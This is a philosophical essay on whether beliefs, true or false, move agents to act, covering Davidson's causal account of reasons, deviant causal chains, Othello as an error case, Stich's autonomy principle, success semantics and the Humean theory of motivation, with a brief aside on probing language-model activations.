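# Do beliefs, true or false, move agents to act?

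## What is a belief, and what does it mean to say that it moves an agent?

A belief is the attitude a person has when she regards something as true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). This is wider than the everyday sense, in which "I believe so" tends to signal doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the philosophers' sense implies neither uncertainty nor long reflection. People believe, for example, that they have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, and at any moment they are thinking about almost none of their beliefs.

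What a person believes is a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses, so that "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. People can take different attitudes to a single proposition. One driver believes that a bridge is open, another hopes that it is, a third doubts it. For questions about action it helps to build the use of a belief into the definition: a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and that the agent relies on in reasoning and acting. (Philosophers dispute whether information that an agent holds but never uses counts as belief.)

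Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief is how confident an agent is in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Betting gives a rough measure of it. Someone who is 0.9 confident that the bridge is open should think 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is.

"Desire" also has a technical sense, which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* defines as a motivational mental state. The philosopher Donald Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, uses "pro attitudes" for almost anything that can incline a person to act, from moral principles and economic prejudices to a passing fancy. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, for example, without once believing that it would be worth doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to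 take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, the theory would count a woman who tends to stutter as wanting to stutter. Even with it, the theory seems to count a tennis player as wanting to double fault if nerves make him serve in a way he believes will cause one. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to things seeming good, or to learning from reward.

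Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. In her 1957 book *Intention*, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, he has to change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher Michael Smith later restated the metaphor in terms of what each state tends to do. When a person sees that a bridge is closed, her belief that it is open tends to disappear, while her desire that it be open tends to last and to dispose her to try to get it opened.

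### The standard account, with an example

On the standard account, an agent desires some outcome and believes that a certain action would bring it about, and the desire and belief together cause her to perform it. The action would satisfy her desire if the belief were true. In the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) traces this account back at least to David Hume and the idea that a belief on its own will not move anyone. The account long dominated psychology and philosophy and still dominates economics, where theorists infer people's preferences from their choices. Some philosophers deny that a belief always needs a separate desire to move an agent.

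Davidson gave the account its best-known form in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He used the term "primary reason" for the pair of a pro attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. In conversation, stating one half of the pair is usually enough to explain an action. A sailor who says she is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing does not need to add that she wants to stop it. The pair explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He did one thing, but his wish for light explains why he turned on the light, not why he alerted the prowler.

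None of this amounts to a law of behaviour, because the agent may have a stronger conflicting desire. Davidson pointed out in a later essay that she may also want something, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and fail to connect the two. People do not draw every conclusion that follows from their beliefs, and he thought we should no more expect them to act on every reason they have.

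Degrees of belief make the account more exact. Suppose a driver wants to keep her journey as short as she can. The bridge route takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open and 60 if it is closed. The long road always takes 35. She is 0.9 confident that the bridge is open, so her expected time by the bridge, the average of the two outcomes weighted by her confidence in each, is

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 minutes.

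That is less than 35, so she takes the bridge. For any confidence *p*, the expected time by the bridge is 20*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 40*p*, which equals 35 when *p* is 0.625. Below that, she takes the long road. A drop in her confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 would therefore not change her route, but a much smaller drop, from 0.65 to 0.6, would.

The calculation does not include whether the bridge is in fact open. That determines whether she arrives after 20 minutes or 60, but she has already chosen by then. What she wants does matter. If the same driver, with the same 0.9 confidence, has a train to catch in 40 minutes and no other concern, she should take the long road, because it gets her there in time for certain and the bridge does so only nine times in ten.

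### Three views of what having a belief consists in

Philosophers who agree that the driver believes the bridge is open may still disagree about what it is for her to have that belief. Representationalists hold that something in her head represents the bridge as open, roughly as a computer holds a value in memory. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls this probably the dominant model, though he rejects it. Storing a representation is not enough to make it a belief. Jerry Fodor, who thought the stored items were sentences in an inner "language of thought", required that such a sentence also play the role of a belief, so that the driver can recall it when it bears on some conclusion and use it to work out how to get what she wants.

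Fred Dretske, another representationalist, started with simpler internal states whose function is to track features of the world. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this guides them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets represent a direction, but Dretske did not credit the bacteria with beliefs. He held that believing takes a connected set of such systems, which the organism acquires partly by learning and which are available to guide its behaviour. Philosophers also disagree about the format of beliefs. If beliefs are like sentences, changing one leaves the others as they were until the thinker works out the consequences. If they are like a map, changing one changes others at once, just as moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else. The sentence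 view makes it easier to understand how people come to hold inconsistent beliefs.

According to dispositionalists, the driver's belief that the bridge is open consists in being disposed to say so if asked, to show surprise at a barrier across the road, and to count on the crossing when making plans. Stich, in *The Theory-Theory*, describes a difficulty for the strict version of this view, which admits only outward behaviour. A man who believes that snow is white will say so when asked only if he knows the language, notices the question, wishes to share his opinion and has no stronger wish to hide it. Each condition brings in another mental state, so the definition is false if it leaves the conditions out and circular if it includes them. Another difficulty is the believer who never shows the belief, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong. Most of today's dispositionalists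 no longer reduce belief to behaviour and also count private reactions, including what a person says to herself and what she feels. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel compares a belief to a character trait, since each is a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it and that nobody could list in full.

For interpretationists, whether an agent has a belief depends on how well attributing it helps an observer make sense of the agent. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can predict a diver's path through the air from physics, and a jogger's rising pulse from what hearts are for, but that to predict most of what people do we have to attribute beliefs and desires to them and assume they will act rationally. On his account, to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that this method captures well. Suppose a woman boards up her windows, makes some phone calls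 and stocks up on food. Physics would not show what these actions have in common, but they all make sense if she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would have beliefs by this standard. He and Davidson, who held a similar view, also accepted that two incompatible interpretations might sometimes fit equally well, with no further fact to decide between them.

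In everyday cases, the three views agree about who believes what. They disagree about an imagined alien in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief, who becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan and behaves just like his neighbours, though his internal workings are unknown. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can say right away that he believes tax returns are due on April 15, while a strict representationalist would first want to examine those workings.

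The choice of view also affects what "moves" could mean. A stored representation can set off a movement as one part of a machine sets off another. A disposition is more like a crack in a plate, which helps to explain why the plate broke when something hit it. It is harder to see how a pattern that an observer finds in someone's behaviour could cause that behaviour, yet Davidson, who held a view of this kind, did the most to persuade philosophers that beliefs are causes.

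### Why most philosophers take "because she believed it" to be causal

In 1963 many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute. They argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but wanting to turn on the light seems tied by its meaning to turning it on. They also argued that causation requires laws, and no law guarantees that people with a given reason will act on it.

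Davidson replied that how people describe two events has no bearing on whether one caused the other. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by its wording, but the fire still had a cause. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of one newspaper causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of another, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, even though no law relates events by page number. Similarly, a law may cover a reason and an action under different descriptions, perhaps neurological ones. People can also know that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows.

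Davidson's positive argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and the poisoner may be wrong about which motive led him to do it. Both motives, each with its matching belief, make the poisoning look reasonable from his point of view, so looking reasonable cannot single out the one he acted on. Davidson concludes that he acted on the motive that caused the action. He supported this partly by pointing to the lack of a rival account. Those who said that reasons merely place an action in an intelligible pattern had not explained what "because" means when we say that someone acted because of a reason.

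The driver could be in the same position. Suppose she also likes to pass her old school, which is on the way to the bridge. A natural test is to ask what she would have done with only one of these two reasons. If she would have taken the long road on a morning when she was only 0.5 confident in the bridge, her belief about the bridge made a difference. If she would have gone past the school regardless, perhaps it did not. The test is imperfect, since each reason might have been enough by itself, but it lets us treat the question as one about causes and gives us some idea of how to answer it.

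However, a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it an action done for a reason. Davidson himself gave the standard example. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go on purpose.

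Philosophers call such routes from state to movement deviant causal chains. Some go wrong outside the agent's body, as in Daniel Bennett's story of a gunman who tries to shoot a man and misses by a mile, but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the intended victim to death. Requiring events to follow the agent's plan, at least roughly, might rule out the gunman's case but not the climber's, which goes wrong before the plan begins. It also doesn't help to require that the belief and desire first make the climber want to loosen his hold, because one can still ask how that want caused the loosening. Davidson concluded that belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way" and despaired of spelling out what that way is. By 1978 he was calling his account incomplete and unsatisfactory.

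In Singh's reconstruction in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Anscombe held that acting for a reason cannot consist in a causal connection between a belief and a movement, because whatever connection one finds, it will always make sense to ask whether the agent acted for the sake of the end. On her view, reasons are what the agent can offer in answer to a certain kind of "Why?", and to give a reason is to interpret the action, not to say what produced it. When someone waves her hand to get a friend's attention, that is her reason because she understands herself, in waving, to be getting his attention. Her understanding gives the action its structure and is not a separate event that comes first and causes her arm to move. Since this view leaves no gap between reason and action, no causal chain between them can go astray, although Singh notes that at least one critic has argued that a similar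 problem comes back in another form.

If an agent's reason is whatever made sense of the action from her own point of view, she cannot be mistaken about it or discover it years later in psychoanalysis. Anscombe rejected outright the idea of discovering a reason in psychoanalysis, and Singh takes her to be committed to ruling out mistakes as well. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, partly because psychological research since the 1970s purports to show people making up reasons for what they have done. If a poisoner sincerely says he acted out of mercy, Davidson can allow that he is wrong, while Anscombe apparently has to accept what he says.

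The climber example seems to show less than Anscombe wanted. It shows that a belief and a desire can cause a movement without being the reasons for it, but not that they could be the reasons for it while causing nothing. The case of the two motives makes that second possibility hard to accept. The causal view has survived without the missing definition, and an entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as still the dominant position. In the causal sense, a belief moves an agent when it helps cause her action through her reasoning, so that with a different belief she would often have acted differently.

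The same question arises for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, to answer questions and carry out tasks. As a model processes an input, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small model that reads information from these activations, such as whether the input sentence is true. They can also steer the model, which means changing its activations while it runs to see whether its output changes.

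## Does it matter to an action whether the belief behind it is true?

At the end of Shakespeare's *Othello*, Othello smothers his wife Desdemona because Iago has falsely persuaded him that she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity can't have caused her death, because it never happened, yet if asked for his reason, Othello would have said that she had betrayed him. Philosophers call this an error case because the agent acts on a false belief.

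The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses Othello's murder of Desdemona to distinguish three things people call reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Othello had none, even supposing that infidelity could ever favour murder, because Desdemona was faithful. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts, and Othello's seems to be that Desdemona was unfaithful. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the agent acted, in this case that Othello believed she was unfaithful. This explanation is correct even though his belief was false, because he did hold that belief.

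The same fact can favour an action, motivate the agent and explain what she did. If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, and it will, then that fact does all three. But a consideration can also motivate an action without favouring it, even when the agent has made no error. A corrupt minister might bring in the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. She is right that it will, but that is no reason for a minister to tax anything. And some facts explain an action even though the agent did not take them into account. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of ‘belief’*, gives the case of Arthur, who shouts at a traffic warden because he is angry, but does not treat his anger as a reason to shout.

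### What moved Othello?

On the view of Davidson and Michael Smith, Othello was moved by his own state of mind, which consisted of believing that Desdemona was unfaithful and having a desire, such as the desire to defend his honour. Philosophers call this view psychologism, and it was dominant for decades after Davidson's 1963 paper. It is appealing because Othello's state of mind was real, and an infidelity that never happened cannot move anyone. Even a real infidelity would not have moved him if he had known nothing about it.

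Alvarez accepts that a person has to be aware of a consideration before it can motivate her, but she doesn't think this makes the reason a state of mind. A shopper has to have money to pay with it, but she pays with the money, not with her having it. Alvarez blames part of the confusion on the word "belief", which can mean either a person's believing something or the thing she believes. Suppose a woman gives her cousin money because he tells her he needs it for the rent, when he really wants a plasma television. When she finds out, she learns that she acted on something false, namely that he needed the money. It is still true that she believed he needed it, so the thing she believed moved her, rather than her believing it.

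Othello's thinking fits the view that motivating reasons are not mental states. While he decides what to do, he thinks about Desdemona's supposed infidelity and hardly at all about his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy added a more formal argument for this view. His "normative constraint" holds that a motivating reason must be the kind of thing that could also favour the action, since it must be possible to act for a good reason. If a man leaves a building because it is on fire, the fire is what favours leaving. If his reason were instead one of his mental states, he would not have left for the reason that made leaving sensible, and the same would be true of everyone who flees a fire.

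A defender of psychologism could say that the man's reason was a fact about his mind, that he believed the building was on fire. This technically meets Dancy's constraint, because such facts do sometimes favour actions. In an example from the philosopher John Hyman, a man goes to a doctor because he is convinced that the security services are after him, and his reason for going is that he believes this. But the example works only because it is unusual. If he had acted on what he believed, he would have gone into hiding. People mostly act on what they think the world is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologism is now a minority view.

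If Othello's reason was what he believed, though, it was false, and philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be a reason. Alvarez thinks it cannot. On her view, a form of factualism, motivating reasons are facts, so someone who acts on a false belief acts on a merely apparent reason. An apparent reason is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer, but the agent still believes it, and it can move her just as well. For the thought that it is raining to make someone take an umbrella, she has to believe it and it has to seem to her to favour taking one, and both can happen when it isn't raining.

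Dancy and others hold that Othello did act for a reason, and that his reason was a false proposition. This view, propositionalism, is attractive because it treats two people alike if they reason in the same way, one from a truth and the other from a falsehood. Peter Unger objects that it leads to statements that sound inconsistent, such as "His reason for hurrying was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't going to close." Alvarez compares such statements with a puzzle that G. E. Moore raised. "I believe it is raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd, while "She believes it is raining, but it isn't" is fine. Unger's sentence sounds inconsistent even in the third person and the past tense. Alvarez attributes this to "because", which she says implies the truth of whatever follows it. Nobody can truly say that Othello killed Desdemona because she was unfaithful, only that he killed her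 because he believed she was.

Dancy is willing to accept that something false can correctly explain an action. Alvarez finds this untenable and unnecessary. She holds that the false thing Othello believed moved him, while the fact that he believed it explains the murder. Her position seems better, since it preserves most of what Dancy wanted without claiming that a falsehood explains anything. Both sides agree that the false belief moved Othello, so the remaining dispute is largely over the word "reason". Those who think reasons are above all things that favour or explain will not call a false proposition a reason, while those who think of reasons as premises in reasoning will.

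### Would a true belief have moved him differently?

If Desdemona had been unfaithful, and Iago had told Othello the same story and shown him the same evidence, Othello would presumably still have killed her. Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, describes a tidier pair of cases. In a game show, the host puts a cheque for a million pounds in one of two boxes, and the contestant wins it by picking the right box. Alison correctly believes that the cheque is in box X, so she picks box X and wins. Bryan believes the same about his cheque, on equally good grounds, but somebody has secretly moved it to box Y, so he picks box X and loses. Both want the money. They differ only in whether their belief is true, and that difference has no effect on which box they choose.

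The position of the cheque can affect Bryan's choice only by affecting Bryan, for instance if he hears someone moving it, and that would change his beliefs. So as long as his beliefs and desires stay the same, the cheque's position can't influence what he picks. The driver in the previous section had likewise chosen the bridge before it mattered whether the bridge was open.

In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, Stephen Stich (1978) considers an exam candidate, Jones, who answers a question as he does because he believes there is no greatest prime number. Jones may know this, or he may believe it without knowing it because he got it from someone who was only guessing. He gives the same answer either way, and Stich draws the general principle that what knowledge adds to belief is "psychologically irrelevant".

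Stich's principle of psychological autonomy is more general. It holds that a theory explaining behaviour should use only properties that a person would share with an atom-for-atom replica, which means properties that depend only on the body's current, internal physical state. A woman may remember seeing the Watergate hearings on television. Her week-old replica never saw them, so it cannot remember them, but it seems to remember them and will say all the same things. A psychological theory should therefore include seeming to remember but not remembering. Stich says the same about seeing and knowing, which he regards as hybrids of something purely psychological and something else, such as the truth of what the person believes. He offers no proof of the principle. He thinks psychologists follow it partly because theories that conform to it have done well and partly out of metaphysical conviction.

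The principle threatens ordinary talk of belief as well as knowledge. Stich has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962, and he says so when asked. His new replica says the same but is wrong, because it has never tasted any wine. Stich argues that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief, so he and his replica have different beliefs although they are physically identical. Under the principle, a psychologist is not allowed to mention this difference.

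Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment extends the difficulty to beliefs that are not about oneself. Twin Earth is a distant planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. When someone on Earth thinks that water is wet, she is thinking about H₂O. Her double on Twin Earth uses the same word but is thinking about the other liquid, even if neither of them knows any chemistry. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011) gives another example. When Stich says that Eisenhower played golf, he means the man whose hand he almost shook during the 1956 presidential campaign. His double means a different statesman, far away, so one of them could be right and the other wrong. What a person believes therefore depends partly on her surroundings and history. Stich inferred that a serious science of behaviour should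 do without the ordinary notion of belief.

Few philosophers agreed with Stich. Some rejected the principle of autonomy, arguing that psychologists can and do cite states that depend on an agent's surroundings. Others questioned whether the doubles' beliefs differ in content. Jerry Fodor accepted both steps of the argument but proposed that psychologists use "narrow content", a technical notion of content on which doubles share their beliefs wherever they live. Stich replied that psychologists who sorted mental states by narrow content could not state many of their generalisations.

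This argument is about what determines the content of a belief, and it barely affects the simpler point about truth. Bryan's belief is false only because somebody moved a cheque. If nobody had, his belief would have been true, but his state of mind would have been the same, as would his history and surroundings up to that moment. He would still have picked box X. Someone can reject Stich's principle because they think content depends on surroundings, and still agree that a belief's truth does nothing extra to bring about the choice.

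Gibbons (2001), in *Knowledge in Action*, raises another objection to the view that truth makes no difference to action. He argues that whether two people do "the same thing" depends on how one describes what they do. Alice sees a red light and presses the brake pedal to stop the car. Her duplicate, with the same beliefs and desires, presses the pedal in a car with faulty brakes and rolls into the intersection. Anyone who thinks truth makes no difference has to find something that both of them did, and it can't be stopping the car. Both pressed the pedal, but in a variation of the case the duplicate's pedal might be stuck, or her sneaker might be glued to the floor so that she can't even move her leg. The only thing both would do in every variation is try to stop. Gibbons thinks that a psychology that explained only attempts would leave out most of what we want to explain, such as why people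 stop at red lights or pay the rent.

He also explains where truth matters. If Alice believes that pressing the pedal will stop the car, the truth of her belief doesn't affect whether she presses the pedal, but it does determine whether she stops the car. That seems right, and a defender of Stich could accept it. The truth of a belief doesn't affect what an agent chooses or attempts, but it affects how much of what she attempts she achieves. Othello believed correctly that smothering Desdemona would kill her, and he killed her. He also believed that killing her would avenge a betrayal, but he failed to avenge one because she had not betrayed him.

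### Truth and success

In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) compares the standard explanation of why a person acts with an explanation of why she gets what she wants. She gets the result she wants because she believes that a certain act will produce it and her belief is true. Only the explanation of her success mentions whether the belief is true; the explanation of her behaviour does not.

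Frank Ramsey in 1927, and J. T. Whyte in 1990, turned the connection between true belief and successful action into an account of truth, which philosophers call success semantics. On their account, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that people who act on it will satisfy their desires. In an example from the philosopher Paul Horwich, Bill wants a beer and believes that he can get one by nodding. The condition that guarantees his success when he acts on this belief is that nodding gets him a beer, so that is what the belief represents.

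Papineau defends a version of this. One difficulty is that most actions depend on several beliefs at once, so the truth of any one of them doesn't guarantee success. Bill, for example, may also need to be right about which of the people behind the bar serves the drinks. Papineau therefore treats an agent's beliefs like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations, and looks for the truth conditions that would make her actions succeed when all the beliefs behind them are true. Another difficulty is that "satisfied", said of a desire, needs explaining as much as "true" does. If true beliefs are the ones that lead to satisfied desires, and satisfied desires are the ones that true beliefs lead to, each is defined only in terms of the other. Papineau turns to biology for an independent account of satisfaction, on which a desire is for whatever result it has the biological function of producing.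 Philosophers who doubt that desires have such functions will need a different account.

False beliefs can also lead to success. Suppose a woman thinks her train leaves at nine when it leaves at eight, and her watch is an hour fast. At a quarter to eight it shows a quarter to nine, so she hurries to the platform and catches the train because her two errors cancel out. If truth were whatever led to success on a given occasion, her beliefs about the timetable and the time would both count as true. Papineau replies that the account concerns what guarantees success whenever someone acts on a belief of that type. The belief that the train leaves at nine worked this once because her watch was wrong by the same amount, and she will miss the train if she acts on that belief after the watch is repaired.

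Deflationists think that none of this gives truth any real work to do. In their view, to call a claim true is just another way of making the claim. "Snow is white" is true if snow is white, and there is no more to truth than that. Horwich explains Bill's success without using the word at all:

- Bill wants a beer and believes that nodding will get him one, so he nods.
- Nodding will in fact get him a beer, perhaps because the bartender knows his habits, so he gets one.

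Saying that Bill's belief was true only repeats that he believed nodding would get him a beer and that it would. The word "true" is useful when we want to generalise. It lets us say that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want, without listing each case.

Gamester thinks Horwich's explanation leaves something out, and he adds a third contestant to show why. Like Bryan, Callum thinks the cheque is in box X and picks that box, but somebody has moved the cheque to box Y. A billionaire in the audience loves box X, and she is so pleased with Callum's choice that she gives him a million pounds. Callum believed that choosing box X would make him a millionaire, and it did, so every step of Horwich's explanation fits him as well as it fits Alison. Yet Callum's win was a coincidence, while Alison's was to be expected.

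Gamester says the most we can do to explain a coincidence is put two separate explanations side by side. The Sun and the Moon each look the size they do because of their own size and distance, and unless someone designed them to match, nothing more explains why they look equally big. Similarly, we can explain why Callum chose box X and why that choice won, but the two explanations are unrelated. In Alison's case they overlap, because the cheque's being in box X is both what she believed and why she won.

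The important difference between the two cases is whether the agent succeeds for the reasons she expected to. A deflationist may point instead to the billionaire, who figures in only one of them. But if Callum had known about the billionaire and had chosen box X to please her, his win would have been no coincidence. Gamester takes this match between an agent's beliefs and the world to be exactly what deflationists refuse to treat as explanatory. A deflationist might still answer that she can describe the match, case by case, without saying "true". Although they disagree about the nature of truth, both can agree that people can expect to succeed when they act on what is so, and usually need luck when they act on what is not.

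Wrenn (2010), in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable*, denies that the truth of a belief is causally relevant even to success. If one brand of claw hammer is sturdy and blue and another is fragile and yellow, the blue hammers drive nails better, but their color doesn't help. Wrenn thinks that true beliefs are likewise often useful, but not because they are true.

He starts from cases in which people act on true beliefs and fail. A woman with a headache believes, correctly, that aspirin will relieve it, but a prankster has filled her aspirin bottle with sugar pills. A darts player believes, correctly, that the crowd will cheer if he hits the bull's-eye, and he misses. There are also false beliefs that lead to success. Wrenn then picks out all the beliefs, true or false, such that anyone who acted on them would achieve the end in question, and he calls these beliefs helpful. If a belief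 is helpful, it makes no further difference whether it is true. Writing P for probability, given that someone acts on the belief,

P(success | helpful and true) = P(success | helpful) = 1.

When one factor makes another irrelevant to the probability of an outcome in this way, philosophers say that the first screens off the second. A screened-off factor is not a cause of the outcome, so Wrenn concludes that truth does not cause success.

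One complaint is that helpfulness is an artificial property, defined to guarantee success. Wrenn replies that truth is no more natural, because whether a belief is true depends on what it is about, and that depends on a mixed collection of links between brain states and the world. For example, the link between someone's thoughts about water and water itself has little in common with the link between her thoughts about prime numbers and the numbers themselves.

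Even if that is so, the argument seems to prove too much. We could call a hammer "helpful" if anyone who swung it at a nail would drive the nail in. Given that a hammer is helpful, it makes no further difference whether it is sturdy, so by the same reasoning its sturdiness would be as causally irrelevant as its being blue. Yet Wrenn treats sturdiness as a cause of driving nails well. A property defined by the result it leads to will screen off whatever produces that result. Wrenn's examples support a more modest conclusion. The darts player shows that a true belief about how to get something is not enough to get it, because the agent also has to carry out the action successfully. The woman with the headache had a true belief, but she also falsely believed that the pills in the bottle were aspirin.

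People also succeed in whole families of actions. Philip Kitcher's example is Ophelia, who almost never gets lost around Elsinore because she relies on an accurate map. Suppose she has memorised it. If we explained each of her successful walks separately, we would miss the pattern and could not predict that she will also find her way to places she has not yet visited. Wrenn, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, agrees that this systematic success needs its own explanation. Kitcher thought the explanation required a theory on which truth consists partly in causal links between Ophelia's thoughts and the things they are about. Wrenn answers that such links only determine what the map represents. A map with the same links could be full of mistakes. And if lightning destroyed the part of her brain that stores the map, and a perfect copy formed there by a freak accident, the copy would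 guide her just as well without any of the old links.

Wrenn's criticism leaves intact the plain explanation that Ophelia gets where she is going because things in Elsinore are mostly where she thinks they are, which neither he nor deflationists dispute. That explanation is enough for someone who wants to know why a person achieves what she does and is not concerned with the theory of truth.

### Knowledge, luck and how long an action lasts

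Some philosophers hold that a full explanation of what people do on purpose has to cite knowledge, not just true belief. Gibbons tells three stories in which Cindy buys a lottery ticket and wins. In the first, the lottery is fair, and she knows that her chances are a million to one. In the second, she has good grounds for thinking that someone has rigged the lottery in her favour, but nobody has. Her belief that she will win is true and justified, but she still wins by luck. She wins intentionally only in the third story, where someone really has rigged the lottery and she knows it.

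In another of Gibbons's examples, Bobby plants a bomb in his uncle's house and presses a button on a remote control, intending to kill him. The bomb goes off only because a satellite designed to prevent bombings intercepts the signal and sends the uncle a warning on a frequency that happens to detonate the bomb. Bobby has no idea how the device works, so nothing goes against his plan, and he is right that pressing the button will blow up the house. Gibbons says Bobby still does not blow it up intentionally, because he is right by accident. This plausibly handles deviant causal chains that go wrong outside the agent's body. It is less clear that it helps with Davidson's climber, who knew what would happen if he let go of the rope.

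Hyman makes a similar claim about reasons. If someone bets heavily on a horse called Pegasus because of a hunch, and Pegasus wins, the fact that Pegasus would win did not guide the bet. Good grounds do not help if they are unconnected with the fact. If a man sets off for his appointment because a stopped clock shows five, and it happens to be five, he has also been lucky. Hyman concludes that a person can act in the light of a fact only if she knows it.

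Dustin Locke disagrees that acting in the light of a fact requires knowing it. He imagines a man driving through countryside full of barn façades who happens to be looking at a real barn. Most philosophers say that the man does not know it is a barn, since any of the façades would have fooled him. Still, if he drives towards it, it seems that he may do so in the light of the fact that it is a barn. Locke's example suggests that acting in the light of a fact requires a real connection with it, for instance through sight, but that this connection can fall short of knowledge.

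The examples of Cindy, Bobby and the man who bets on Pegasus show how to describe an action that has turned out as the agent hoped. They do not show that anyone would have chosen differently if they had known something rather than just believed it. An example in Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) bears on what the agent goes on to do. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, although his risk of getting caught grows the longer he stays. Williamson's explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house.

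Williamson argues that a burglar is more likely to search a house all night for a diamond if he knows there is one there than if he merely has a true belief that there is. Knowledge therefore explains such a search better than true belief alone. A burglar with only a true belief might hold it because someone told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would look under the bed, find nothing and probably go home. His belief that there was a diamond in the house would be true, but it would rest on a falsehood that he was bound to discover. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond in the house does not base his belief on such a falsehood, so finding nothing under the bed is less likely to put him off.

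This is consistent with what Stich said about the exam. Jones is done once he gives his answer, so his belief has no time to change. As the two burglars climb in through the window, they may be equally confident and make the same choice. They differ only later, when one of them finds evidence that undermines his belief.

A burglar who knows there is a diamond in a house might search for it all night. A sceptic can reply that the strength of his grounds keeps him searching, not his knowledge as such. Suppose a second burglar has seen a convincing but forged inventory that lists a diamond in the house. He too might search all night, and he might search longer than the first, because there is no diamond to find. A stubborn burglar with no grounds at all could outlast them both. If we knew how confident each man was, what evidence he had and how he would react to an empty drawer, it is hard to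 see how adding that the first man knew would improve our predictions.

But we seldom know all that, and "he knew" is a short way of saying that his belief was true and that its support was unlikely to be undermined. Gibbons also argues that explanations that cite knowledge can be more general. Greg stops at a red light by pressing a pedal, and Marcia, on a motorcycle, stops by squeezing a lever. They have different beliefs about how to stop, but both know how, and an explanation that mentioned only pedals or only levers would miss this. Gibbons adds that someone who does a thing on purpose is more likely to do it again than someone who does it by luck.

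The sceptic's reply still allows truth to affect how long people go on doing something. Someone who acts on a false belief tends to run into evidence against it, often because she acts on it. Bryan opens an empty box and would not pick it a second time. The woman with the fast watch eventually finds out about the timetable. Experimenters also correct people's false beliefs deliberately, to see whether their behaviour changes. At each moment the agent still does what makes sense given her current beliefs and desires. Truth affects her actions only through the evidence she meets, which changes what she believes and then what she does.

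How much the truth of a belief matters depends on the action. Othello falsely believed that Desdemona had been unfaithful. Killing her took only a few minutes, and she was dead before Iago's wife Emilia told him the truth. If he had decided to divorce her instead, he might have found out in time. Other actions go on for years without testing the belief behind them. A man who scatters salt on his doorstep every evening to keep ghosts away will find each morning that no ghost has come in, and he may reasonably feel that the salt is working.

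## Can a belief move anyone without a desire?

The man who scatters salt on his doorstep believes that salt keeps ghosts away, but he also wants to keep them away. A neighbour who shares his belief but would enjoy a visit from a ghost won't scatter any. Cases like this suggest that people use their beliefs only to work out how to get what they want, and that without some desire they would do nothing. In the eighteenth century, David Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". The view that descends from his, now called the Humean theory of motivation, holds that a belief moves an agent only together with a separate desire.

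If beliefs cannot move anyone without a desire, two people could agree on every fact about a man in pain, including that they ought to help him, and one of them might have no inclination to help. Anti-Humeans have looked for beliefs that can move a person without a desire. Most of their candidates are beliefs about what is good, right or prudent.

### What Humeans claim

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, splits the theory into a claim about action and a claim about reasoning. The first is that nobody acts without a desire, and that the only other mental state an action needs is a belief about how to satisfy that desire. The second is that a person can reason her way to a new desire, or out of an old one, only if a desire is already among her premises. Suppose a woman wants to reach the station and learns that a certain bus goes there. She may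 reason her way to wanting to catch that bus, but she could not have done so from facts about buses alone.

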